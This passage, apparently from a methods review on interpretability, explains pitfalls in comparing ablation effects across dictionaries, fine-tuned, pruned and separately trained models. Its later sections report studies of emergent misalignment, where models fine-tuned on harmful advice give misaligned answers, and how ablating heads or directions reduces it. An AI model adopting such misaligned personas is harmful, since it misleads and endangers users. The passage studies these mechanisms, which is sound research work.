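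They also derive a formula for how similar the effects of two latents are, when the rest of the model is linear:

similarity of effects = similarity of activations × cosine similarity of the changes in output

For the quarter-sized part, this is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the original latent fires most strongly at a token that another part covers, this part can't fire there, so splitting may explain some of the mismatched tokens in Gemma Scope.

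Suvorikova and colleagues compared two dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. The dictionaries differed only in their random seed, and each had a latent whose top tokens were "mom", "dad" and "my". Their method divides each latent's energy among similar latents in the other dictionary. It assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this amount was only 54.76% of the second's energy. The two latents would probably get the same label, but ablating the second removes more.

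Some evidence suggests that splitting shrinks single-latent effects in practice. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, ablating one latent rarely changed a behaviour that the researchers already knew it was tied to. They used steering instead, which works even when other latents carry the same signal. Steering can show what a latent can do, but not how much the model depends on it.

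In a Gemma Scope dictionary, Noël found that latents with a closer neighbour tended to have *larger* effects (rank correlation of 0.22), a pattern that near-duplicates alone would not produce. There was no clear relationship in two other dictionaries. Perhaps dictionaries contain more latents for the concepts that matter most to the model. A close neighbour is therefore a reason to ablate the pair together, but it doesn't justify a fixed upward correction to a single latent's effect.

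### Equal numbers of latents

Ablating the same number of latents in each dictionary doesn't remove the same amount of signal. The ablations being compared can remove different amounts even when only one dictionary is involved. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a direction found by a probe and compared the result with ablating small sets of latents from a dictionary of 16,384.

| What the researchers removed | Statements on which the model's behaviour flipped |
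|---|---|
| The whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents that align with the direction and strongly affect the output | 12.1% |
| The 16 latents that align best with the direction | 6.8% |
| Random latents | 0.7% |

The two chosen sets are the same size, but one has nearly twice the effect of the other. If they had come from different dictionaries, researchers could easily have concluded that one dictionary captured the concept better, even if the difference in effect came only from the selection rule.

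Benchmarks have the same problem when they ablate a fixed number of latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined two such scores from SAEBench, SCR and TPP. SCR measures whether ablating latents removes an unwanted association from a probe, such as one between gender and profession. TPP measures whether ablating latents damages the probe for one class more than the probes for others. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as dictionaries trained for longer, even though reconstruction improved.

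Chanin also used artificial data in which the true features are known. With 10 latents ablated, a perfect dictionary got a lower SCR score than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 ablated, the score had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how well a dictionary recovered the true features. Choosing between dictionaries on either score would be a mistake.

### What a difference between dictionary types shows

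The largest differences between dictionary types come from a study of tasks that a model learns from its prompt. Hoang and colleagues used a ReLU, a TopK and a Matryoshka dictionary, each with about 65,000 latents and trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. In a ReLU dictionary, any number of latents can be active, while a TopK dictionary keeps only a fixed number of the strongest at each token. A Matryoshka dictionary consists of several nested dictionaries of increasing size, trained together.

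The four tasks were copying a word that followed an earlier pattern, giving the label for a set of trigger words, applying a rule about invented categories, and translating a word. For each task and dictionary, Hoang and colleagues selected every latent that fired at the last token on at least 90% of examples and did so consistently across different kinds of prompt. They then ablated the whole set at that token and left the reconstruction error in place. They used only examples that the intact model got right, so accuracy started at 100%.

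Each cell gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, then the average fall for 20 random sets of the same size, with the number of latents in brackets.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 4.3 vs 1.7 (5) | 34.9 vs 4.3 (5) | 35.7 vs 4.2 (4) |
| Labels | 23.5 vs 6.6 (25) | 81.6 vs 6.4 (9) | 80.1 vs 5.3 (14) |
| Rules | 28.7 vs 5.6 (78) | 52.9 vs 4.3 (22) | 82.1 vs 7.9 (20) |
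| Translation | 10.1 vs 1.3 (27) | 27.1 vs 1.8 (14) | 34.0 vs 2.5 (16) |

The selected latents did more damage than the average random set in all 12 cases, which is good evidence that they contribute to the tasks. The ReLU sets did the least damage on every task, although they had the most latents on three of the four.

Every column tests the same model, so the gap between dictionaries is not evidence of how much the model depends on what it does at that token. The gap may arise because the ReLU dictionary spreads the relevant signal over many latents that each fire on fewer than 90% of examples, so the selection rule misses them. The TopK and Matryoshka latents may also have larger activations, so that ablating them changes the residual stream more. The controls matched the selected latents' typical strength and frequency within each dictionary, but nothing equalised the size of this change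 between dictionaries. Hoang and colleagues warn that differences in sparsity make raw counts of latents hard to compare.

Zero ablation is also a problem because these latents fire on nearly every prompt. Setting them to zero may remove a constant offset along with any information about the task, as probably happened with head L12H3. The random controls only partly rule this out because the selected set already contained every latent that met the 90% rule, so the controls must have fired less consistently. Repeating the test with mean ablation, using an average over all four tasks, would help separate the two effects.

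Cho and colleagues tried to identify which part of a dictionary's design causes such differences. They compared latents for the same words in Gemma Scope dictionaries and in BatchTopK dictionaries, which limit the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens. Across 627 matched pairs, ablating the BatchTopK latent did more damage. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, an activation rule that lets a latent fire only above a learned threshold. But when they compared JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries of the same width at one layer, ablating the JumpReLU latents did more damage.

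So the activation rule alone probably doesn't explain the first result. The two comparisons don't show what the cause is, because they used different sets of latents and TopK differs slightly from BatchTopK. The training text and other training settings are still possible explanations.

### Random dictionaries and training seeds

A difference between two trained dictionaries is hard to interpret without knowing how a random one would score. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with parts fixed at random values and scored them on RAVEL, a test of editing facts. In RAVEL, a researcher replaces some of a city's latents with those of another city and checks whether the model changes the country it names without changing other facts. The following results are for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with the standard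 deviation over three seeds.

| Dictionary | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Directions kept within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of random starting values | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.641 ± 0.027 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.562 ± 0.027 |

The dictionary with nearly fixed directions did as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good score on such tests isn't enough to show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

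Nearly fixed directions still leave a lot of room for learning. For example, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start r and 0.6 with a feature f at right angles to r. The encoder also trained freely. Fixing the directions completely lowered the score by about 0.16. In Chanin's tests on another Gemma dictionary, a version with a random encoder and random directions scored 0.291, compared with 0.697 for the trained version. Fully random dictionaries therefore do much worse on this test, but the test doesn't distinguish a fully trained dictionary from one whose directions have hardly moved.

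RAVEL swaps latents between prompts, so its results may not carry over to ablation. Noël made a similar comparison by ablating single latents and measuring KL divergence per unit of norm. By this measure, latents from a trained dictionary had 2.1 times the effect of latents from an untrained one, but only 1.19 times the effect of latents from a dictionary with nearly fixed directions (interval 1.02–1.39).

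Even that small advantage depends on the training settings. The six dictionaries with a shared start form eight pairs of one dictionary with free directions and one with nearly fixed directions, and the ratios for these pairs ranged from 1.007 to 2.297. The largest ratio came from the dictionary with 41 active latents per token. With half as many active latents, each one carries more of the activation, so ablating it does more damage.

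The random seed can also change which dictionary scores best. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka dictionary with three seeds each. When 10 latents were ablated, the best version was different for each seed, on both SCR and TPP. Rerunning the evaluation on the same dictionary also changed the scores. For TPP with 50 latents, two single runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, while the average score was only 0.094.

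Confidence intervals based only on the test texts leave out the variation between seeds. Suvorikova and colleagues measured how much dictionaries with different seeds disagreed on two kinds of story. With five seeds, the standard error of the difference in disagreement between the two kinds was 0.0038 from the choice of seeds and 0.0018 from the choice of texts.

In larger models, much of the disagreement between seeds came from latents with little energy. The weakest latents, which together had about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the mismatch. The strongest, with about half the energy, accounted for 16–29%. Matching a weak latent with one in another dictionary is therefore especially risky.

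### Comparisons that hold up

A fair comparison uses tokens chosen before looking at either dictionary, such as every mention of a city in a set of texts. To measure how much of the concept a latent captures, the average effect should include tokens where the latent is inactive, counted as zero. A second average, over only the tokens where the latents from both dictionaries are active, shows whether they have similar effects. Both averages should exclude the first token of each text, because dictionaries often reconstruct it badly.

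Next, the researcher should choose a set of latents for the whole concept in each dictionary, using the same rule and a separate set of prompts. The researcher can then add latents to the ablation one by one and plot the effect against the length of the combined vector removed, which allows a comparison at equal perturbation norms. For example, if two near-duplicate latents have activations of 2 each, their separate vectors each have a squared length of 4, but the combined vector has a squared length of about 16, not 8. Each set also needs random controls from its own dictionary that match the length of the combined vector.

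A researcher can compare sets of latents from two dictionaries by expressing each set's effect as a percentage of the effect of removing a direction found without either dictionary. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, the better set of 16 latents had 67% of the whole direction's effect and the other had 38%. A set from a second dictionary for the same layer could be compared with these, even if it contained a different number of latents, as long as the researcher used the same statements and tokens.

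A claim about a *type* of dictionary also needs several dictionaries of each type, trained with different seeds. If there are three of each and all three of one type have larger effects than all three of the other, the probability of that ordering by chance is 1 in 20. Researchers who train a new dictionary on a pruned model need the same check, since a new seed alone can change the latents. If only one dictionary of each type is available, the result may not hold for others of the same type.

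## Comparing a model with its fine-tuned or pruned versions

A model is easiest to compare with its own fine-tuned or pruned versions. They have the same layers and heads in the same places, so a researcher can ablate head 4 of layer 21 in both models and know that the heads started out identical. Further training often changes the weights only slightly, and a direction that represents a concept in the original can stay nearly the same.

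Fine-tuning can still change the model's behavior before any ablation, its confidence, its average activations and how well it compensates for a missing head. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that activations had larger norms in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base model.

The direction a researcher wants to ablate can change as well. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used two methods to train Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, moved the activations towards a direction associated with harmful answers. Full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it. After LoRA, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning.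 Ablating the direction in both versions would be a poor comparison, because a rate of 0.3% can't fall by more than 0.3 points.

### Ways to compare two versions

The simplest design applies the same ablation to the base and fine-tuned models, replacing a component's value with its mean in the same model. This measures how much each model relies on the component, but it can't explain a behaviour that only the fine-tuned model has. To study such a behaviour, researchers run both models on the same text and replace the component's value in the fine-tuned model with its value in the base model. This *base replacement* removes only what fine-tuning changed.

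Suppose a head adds 2.0 to a logit difference in the base model and 2.3 in the fine-tuned model, and no later component compensates. Changes to the head's own weights account for 0.1 of the extra 0.3, and changes in earlier layers, which supply the head's input, account for the other 0.2.

| What the researcher does | Fall in the logit difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the head's whole contribution from each model | 2.0 in the base, 2.3 in the fine-tune | How far each model relies on the head |
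| Puts the base's output for the head into the fine-tune | 0.3 | How much fine-tuning changed the head's contribution |
| Puts the base's weights for the head into the fine-tune | 0.1 | How much of that change comes from the head itself |

A head can be essential to both models and still have a base-replacement effect of zero, if fine-tuning left its output alone.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, developed the method of swapping weights. They copy a component from the fine-tune into the base model and calculate how much of the gap between the models this closes:

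restoration = [F(base with the copied component) − F(base)] / [F(fine-tune) − F(base)]

F can be any measure of the behaviour. They measure how closely an internal activation aligns with a direction for following instructions. They use the same formula whether they copy weights or activations, so the two scores are directly comparable. A head that only passes on a changed signal from earlier layers scores high when they copy its activations and near zero when they copy its weights.

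The measured effect of a weight change can depend on whether the new weights are copied into the base model or the old weights into the fine-tuned one. Suppose a head's output is its weight times its input, and fine-tuning doubles both from 1 to 2, so the output rises from 1 to 4. Copying the new weight into the base model raises the output by 1, but copying the old weight into the fine-tuned model lowers it by 2.

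Researchers can also copy only part of an activation. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's activations into the base model within one plane raised accuracy from 36.3% to only 37.3%. Copying them along the main directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%. A null result for one subspace is therefore weak evidence about the whole layer.

Researchers can also compare two fine-tunes of the same base model by transplanting a component's activations from one into the other, or by removing from one a direction found in the other.

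### Replacing five heads in three misaligned models

Training a model on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) tests whether three such models rely on the same heads. Each model is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned with LoRA on one kind of example: harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations for extreme sports.

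In each model, they defined a misalignment direction as the average difference between layer 23 activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They then copied one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the base model and ranked 368 heads by how far each copy turned the base model's activation towards that direction.

Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number would be about 0.001. However, all three training runs used the same random seed, so their LoRA adapters may have started from the same values, and different seeds might give less overlap.

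In the main test, Haseeb and Tahir had each model answer nine prompts 16 times each while they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with the base model's. They compared the results with those from replacing ten random sets of heads in the same layers. The table shows the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact fine-tune | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
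| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Absolute drop | 16.0 points | 38.2 points | 30.6 points |
| Relative drop | 41% | 75% | 73% |
| Excess over random heads | 10.6 points | 42.8 points | 31.5 points |
| 95% interval for the excess | 1.7 to 20.2 | 31.9 to 53.9 | 19.7 to 44.7 |

The replaced heads clearly contribute to misalignment in all three models. Replacement increased the number of coherent answers, so garbled text can't explain the drops in misalignment. Replacing the medical model's five heads in a model fine-tuned on *good* medical advice hardly changed that model's preference between aligned and misaligned answers.

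How much more the heads matter in the finance model depends on the measure. The effect there is 2.4 times the medical model's by absolute drop, 1.8 times by relative drop and 4.0 times by excess over random heads. The excess gives the largest ratio partly because replacing random heads lowered the medical model's rate by 5.4 points and raised the finance model's by 4.6.

The claim that replacement had a larger effect in the finance model is much better supported. The finance model started higher than the medical model and ended lower, so its drop is larger on any scale that preserves the order of the rates. The sports model also started higher than the medical model and ended lower, but its starting rate was only 2.8 points higher, which could be noise.

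### Why the medical model changed least

The medical model's misalignment may depend less on attention heads, or its top five heads may make up less of the mechanism behind it. Copying each model's top five heads into the base model helps distinguish these explanations. On ten other prompts, copying the heads closed 22% of the gap along the misalignment direction for the medical model, 48% for the finance model and 52% for the sports model. The top five heads therefore seem to make up a smaller part of the mechanism in the medical model than in the other two.

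Haseeb and Tahir's transplants provide another clue. They took the three shared heads from one fine-tune and put their activations into another. Instead of generating new answers, each model scored a fixed pair of answers to each prompt. The score S is the average log-probability per token of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. They calculated

recovery ratio = (S with the donor's heads − S with the base's heads) / (S with the model's own heads − S with the base's heads)

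In the table, the first number in each cell is the rise in the average score when the donor's heads replace the base's. The number in brackets is the recovery ratio, averaged over prompts. A ratio of 1 means the donor's heads have the same effect as the model's own.

| Source of the heads | In the medical model | In the finance model | In the sports model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.057 (1.00) | 0.070 (0.59) | 0.081 (0.83) |
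| Finance | 0.058 (1.10) | 0.120 (1.00) | 0.109 (1.04) |
| Sports | 0.055 (1.19) | 0.111 (0.98) | 0.100 (1.00) |

The medical model responded almost identically to all three sets of heads. The finance heads raised the score by 0.120 in the finance model but by only 0.058 in the medical model. If the medical model had responded to the finance heads as strongly as the finance model did, the ratio would have been about 2.1, well above the reported interval of 0.74 to 1.47. The medical heads had less effect in the finance model than the finance heads did.

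So both explanations are partly right. The medical model's three heads carry less of the change, and the rest of that model responds less to these heads, whichever fine-tuned model they come from. This supports the claim that the medical model depends less on these three heads, but not that it depends less on attention heads in general. Haseeb and Tahir could test the broader claim by replacing more heads in each model until the rate stops falling, then doing the same with the MLP blocks, which LoRA also changed. They should also use new answer pairs, because the medical model generated all the existing ones.

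To avoid dividing by a number close to zero, Haseeb and Tahir left out any prompt on which the recovery ratio's denominator had an absolute value of 0.01 or less. This excluded one prompt for the finance model. The medical model's denominator on the same prompt was about 0.02, so the prompt stayed in and gave a ratio of 2.73 for the sports heads. Without it, the average ratio falls from 1.19 to 0.99. Dividing the average scores instead of averaging the ratios gives 0.96 (0.055/0.057), so there is no good evidence that the sports heads have more effect than the medical model's own heads.

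*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) is stricter and reports a ratio only when the confidence interval for its denominator excludes zero. The sign of the denominator also matters, because a ratio can be high on a prompt where the heads reduce a model's preference for the misaligned answer. On one prompt, each model's own heads lowered this preference. The finance heads lowered the medical model's preference more than its own heads did, which gave a ratio of 2.32.

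### Removing another fine-tune's direction

Evidence conflicts on whether a misalignment direction from one fine-tune works in another. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Anna Soligo and colleagues in 2025. As Nadaf reports their results, one fine-tune gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Removing its layer-24 misalignment direction at every layer cut this rate to 0.25%. Removing the direction only at layer 24, which lets later layers add it back, cut the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction from two fine-tunes trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. Directions found in different fine-tunes had cosine similarities above 0.8 at all but four layers.

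Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found the opposite with a more distant pair. They fine-tuned one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, then removed each model's direction from the medical model.

| Direction removed from the medical model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

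The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged −0.04 across layers, so removing the code direction leaves the medical direction almost intact. The increase must come from something else that the ablation changed. Li and colleagues report no random control, so it is unclear whether the increase is specific to the code direction. Removing a direction is also a form of zero ablation, so the increase may come from the loss of a constant offset. Mean ablation would test this.

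These results are compatible because the training data differed in format as well as subject. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. In Qwen, the direction from medical advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original medical direction. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found low similarities between directions from different domains, at every layer. Researchers should therefore check the cosine similarity before transferring a direction to a second model. If it is low, a small effect in that model may only mean that its misalignment lies along a different direction.

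The effect of removing a subspace also depends on whether it is removed during or after fine-tuning. Nadaf found a four-dimensional subspace linked to reckless personas in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing it throughout fine-tuning on harmful data cut misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. Removing the persona subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model generated answers, reduced misalignment by just 36% (interval 17% to 52%).

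Only the second result measures what a finished model depends on. In the first, the subspace was removed during training, so training produced a different model. That model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, so Nadaf can't tell whether removing the subspace prevented misalignment specifically or the broader ability to play a bad character.

The 36% is also not comparable with the 98% fall that Soligo and colleagues found by removing a direction at every layer, because Nadaf removed a different subspace, at three layers, and used other questions. The choice of questions can affect the result. Nadaf points out that the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment found it in 20% of answers to eight selected questions but in only 6% of answers to a set of 48.

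Removing a direction also differs from pushing activations away from it. Drake and Eberstadt found that removing a model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 21% to 10%. But when they steered another model away from the direction during training, its misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. Removal sets the activation along the direction to zero, whereas steering can make it strongly negative, and training may then overcompensate. Describing both operations as suppressing the direction would hide this difference.

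### Smaller effects after pruning

Pruning deletes some of a model's weights to reduce the compute needed to run it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, studied three small models before and after deleting 30% of the weights. They trained separate dictionaries for the original and pruned models, ablated one latent at a time by setting it to zero, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the ablation.

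| | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean KL per latent, original | 0.695 | 0.907 | 0.497 |
| Mean KL per latent, pruned | 0.268 | 0.684 | 0.565 |
| Change in KL | −61% | −25% | +14% |
| Variance the dictionary leaves unexplained | 0.367 → 0.350 | 0.409 → 0.402 | 0.356 → 0.373 |
| Perplexity | 64 → 822 | 410 → 489 | 17.7 → 20.9 |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning forces the Gemma models to distribute information more widely, so that each latent matters less, and that Llama may compensate in another way. But the fall in the Gemma models has several other possible causes.

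The first is the dictionaries' own errors. The published procedure replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, so the KL divergence may include the reconstruction error. The results suggest that it does. In each model, the average effect of the 100 latents that best matched one in the other dictionary differed by at most 1.2% from that of the 100 that matched worst. Such a small difference would be expected if most of the damage came from an error common to every ablation. The unexplained variance also moved in the same direction as the KL divergence in all three models, but it changed by at most about 5%, so it can't explain a 61% fall on its own.

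Damage to the model could explain more of the fall. A perplexity of 822 means that the pruned Gemma 3's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 822 equally likely tokens. Any ablation has less to disrupt in a model that makes little use of the text. At the extreme, a model that makes the same prediction for every prompt would have a KL divergence of zero for every latent, even though its information would not be widely distributed. But damage can't be the whole explanation either, because perplexity rose by about a fifth in both Gemma 2 and Llama, while their ablation effects moved in opposite directions.

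Another possible cause is the distance each ablation moved the activation, which Borobia and colleagues don't report. If pruning shortens the activations, removing a latent may remove a shorter vector. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a vector 38% shorter would be enough to produce Gemma 3's fall. This estimate is rough, because a KL divergence of 0.7 is not small.

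The latents also differ before and after pruning. Even on a single model, dictionaries trained with different seeds shared only 1–4% of their latents. Borobia and colleagues found a much higher overlap (67%) between dictionaries for the original and pruned Gemma 3, but they used only one seed for this comparison. If both dictionaries started from the same random values, latents that rarely fired may have matched because training hardly moved them. That might also explain the study's main finding, that rare latents survive pruning best. Every dictionary also used exactly 64 latents per token, so pruning couldn't increase the number used at any one token.

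A better test would use one dictionary for both models. This looks practical, because Google's existing dictionary for Gemma 3 left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model and only 1.6% after the same pruning. A researcher could then remove the same latents at the same tokens, leave the reconstruction error in place and compare the lengths of the vectors removed. If pruning distributes information more widely, removing a single latent should have less effect in the pruned model, while removing a large group of latents together should have about the same effect in both.

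### Latents wrongly labelled as new

A *crosscoder* is a dictionary trained on two models at once, such as a base model and its chat version. Each latent has a single activation but two directions, one for each model. If the base model's direction has almost no length, researchers label the latent chat-only, meaning the concept seems to exist only in the chat model.

A wrong label makes the comparison of ablation effects wrong too. Ablating a chat-only latent in the base model subtracts a vector of almost zero length, so the effect is close to zero whether or not the base model uses the concept. The result would look like evidence that only the chat model depends on the concept.

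Minder and colleagues found two ways in which this can happen. Both come from the penalty that early crosscoders used to keep the number of active latents low:

penalty = activation × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base, the penalty can shrink the base direction to zero, leaving the concept in the base model's reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

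The other problem, *latent decoupling*, arises because the sparsity penalty is no lower for one shared latent than for two separate ones. If a concept has activation f and both directions have length 1, the penalty for a shared latent is f × (1 + 1) = 2f. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent for the same concept add f each, which also totals 2f. The crosscoder can therefore represent one concept as two latents, one for each model.

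To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues scale a chat-only latent's direction to best fit each model's activations, then divide the base model's scale by the chat model's. This ratio should be near 0 if the latent is really specific to chat, and near 1 if both models use it equally. They also calculate the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction, where a high value points to decoupling, and for its error, where a high value points to shrinkage.

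"Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning" tests whether latents that a crosscoder labels chat-only are really specific to the chat model. Early crosscoders were trained with an L1 penalty, which can cause false labels in two ways. It can shrink a latent's base-model decoder to zero even though the base model uses that latent, or it can split a concept both models share into a separate latent for each. In Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the 3,176 latents that the L1 crosscoder labelled chat-only failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no L1 penalty, mostly avoided both problems.

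They then checked whether the chat-specific labels matched what the chat model uses. They added groups of latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents ranked more chat-specific by direction length closed 50% of the prediction gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the other half closed 6%. With the early crosscoder, the half ranked more chat-specific did no better than the other half.

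The choice of text matters here too. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on the special tokens that mark who is speaking. Ablating these latents on plain text, which lacks those tokens, would miss much of their effect.

BatchTopK can make the opposite mistake, missing real changes, when fine-tuning is narrow. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that small, rare changes do little to improve reconstruction, so the limited number of active latents is used for concepts that both models share. They add a training term for the difference between the two models' activations and reserve some latents for it. In ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including several with emergent misalignment, their method found latents that changed the trained behaviour when used for steering. If an ordinary crosscoder finds nothing new in a narrow fine-tune,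 a researcher can check the result with base replacement, which doesn't need a dictionary.

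## Comparing separately trained models

Separately trained models start from different random weights, so they have no parts in common. Head 4 of layer 21 in one model is no more related to head 4 of layer 21 in another than to any other head. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers and one in Qwen2.5-7B is a list of 3,584, so a direction from one can't be ablated in the other. Lengths have no common unit, because a vector of length 5 may be a tiny part of one model's residual stream and a large part of another's. Layer numbers aren't comparable either, since layer 20 is late in a 28-layer model but only a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one.

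Model families also split text into tokens differently. If a word is one token in model A and three in model B, a total loss increase of 0.6 is 0.6 per token in A and 0.2 per token in B. Comparing the total loss over the same text avoids this discrepancy.

Some models that appear to be trained separately are related. Meta made Llama-3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and training the pruned models to imitate larger Llama models. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* therefore warns against treating the three as independent evidence about the effect of model size.

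### Matching components by what they do

Separately trained models have no shared numbering of components, but a researcher can define a component by its function and look for it in each model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does this for induction heads. It gives each model repeated blocks of random tokens and picks the five heads that attend most to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

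Heads that behave alike can still matter to different degrees. Mean-ablating the five heads removed 4.7% of the benefit from repetition in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, although the five mattered on their own in four models. The paper attributes the low figures to compensation, so they don't show that these two models barely use induction.

Ablating five heads removes 1.3% of the heads in GPT-2 medium but only 0.5% of those in Pythia-2.8B. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) instead ablates the same percentage of heads in models of three sizes, and compares each model's loss after ablation with its loss before. Percentages still need care in looped models, where the paper counts each repeated run of a head separately, because ablating 10% of the runs is not the same as ablating 10% of the heads.

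A fair control may not exist in every model. In Pythia-2.8B, *The Communication Map* also ablated a larger group of 443 of the 1,024 heads, which removed 97.1% of the benefit. The control from the same layers removed 90.5%, but it shared 222 heads with the group. A control of equal size drawn from heads outside the group removed 2.9%. The group therefore removed 6.6 or 94.2 percentage points more than its control, depending on which control is used, and either figure is comparable with another model's only if both models use the same kind of control.

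How the function is defined can also determine the result. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons tied to Chinese or English in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They first ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the loss and set the top ones to zero. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When they instead ranked neurons in nine of the models by how strongly they fired for each language, each language gave a significant result in seven of the nine, so the apparent contrast between Chinese and English came from the ranking method.

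### Relative depth and relative strength

Dividing a layer's number by the model's total number of layers gives its relative depth, but two models may process information differently at the same relative depth. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered 14 models along directions for moral concerns such as care and fairness, and selected the layer where each model responded best. They list layer 3 for the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 31 for the 32-layer Mistral-7B base model. Wu and colleagues found that all five of their smaller Qwen3 models did best at about 80% depth, but that was the deepest of the three options they tested. Selecting each model's layer by the same procedure, using examples kept out of the final test, is safer than matching relative depths.

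Strength needs a common unit too. A researcher can add a direction with a length equal to a set share of the residual stream's own length:

h′ = h + c‖h‖d

Here d is a direction of length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and c is the share. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in three models because a vector of fixed length would have little effect in one place and overwhelm the activation in another.

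They scale the change by the length of each token's activation, whereas Yu and colleagues use the layer's average activation length, measured on 10,000 web documents. The two rules can differ greatly if a researcher also steers the first token, whose activation is unusually long in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a change scaled to 0.1 of the first token's activation length can add a vector 31 times as long as an ordinary activation.

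Yu and colleagues use different units for different comparisons. To compare layers within a model, they measure how much the answers to a moral questionnaire change per unit of absolute length. To compare models, they measure the change per unit of relative strength. The two slopes are linked by

relative slope = absolute slope × average length of the residual stream

The stream usually gets longer with depth, so relative slopes favour late layers. The invented figures below show how the ranking can reverse.

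| | Layer 10 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the residual stream | 20 | 100 |
| Change in score per unit of length | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Change in score per unit of relative strength | 4 | 10 |

Yu and colleagues choose layers by absolute slope to avoid this bias. Absolute slope isn't neutral either, because a vector of length 1 is a larger share of the residual stream at an early layer than at a later one.

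The bias towards late layers can also return in comparisons between models, because the selected layers differ. The paper reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer. But for Qwen2.5-7B it lists layer 18 before tuning and layer 3 after it. The residual stream is probably shorter at layer 3, which would lower the relative slope even if the model responded just as strongly to each unit of length. This can't explain every result. In Llama-3.1-8B the slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42 with the same layer listed for both versions, and in Mistral-7B it rose from 0.13 to 2.62 although the layer moved from 31 to 11. Publishing the relative slope, the slope per unit of length and the stream's length at each selected layer would let readers separate changes in the model's response from changes in the stream's length.

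The same relative strength can disrupt two models by different amounts. At a strength of −0.4, the Mistral-7B base model lost 4.65 points on a general-knowledge test, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct lost 0.15. Wu and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. The dose used by Ahmad and colleagues comes closer to a common unit because it measures a change relative to the signal. Dividing by a reference intervention avoids activation units, but the reference has to work in both models.

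### Strength in steering and in ablation

A researcher can choose the strength of steering, but ablation removes whatever the model carries, so the researcher can only measure how much it removed. In the invented example below, each 1% of the stream's length removed lowers the logit difference by 0.1 in both models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the residual stream | 100 | 20 |
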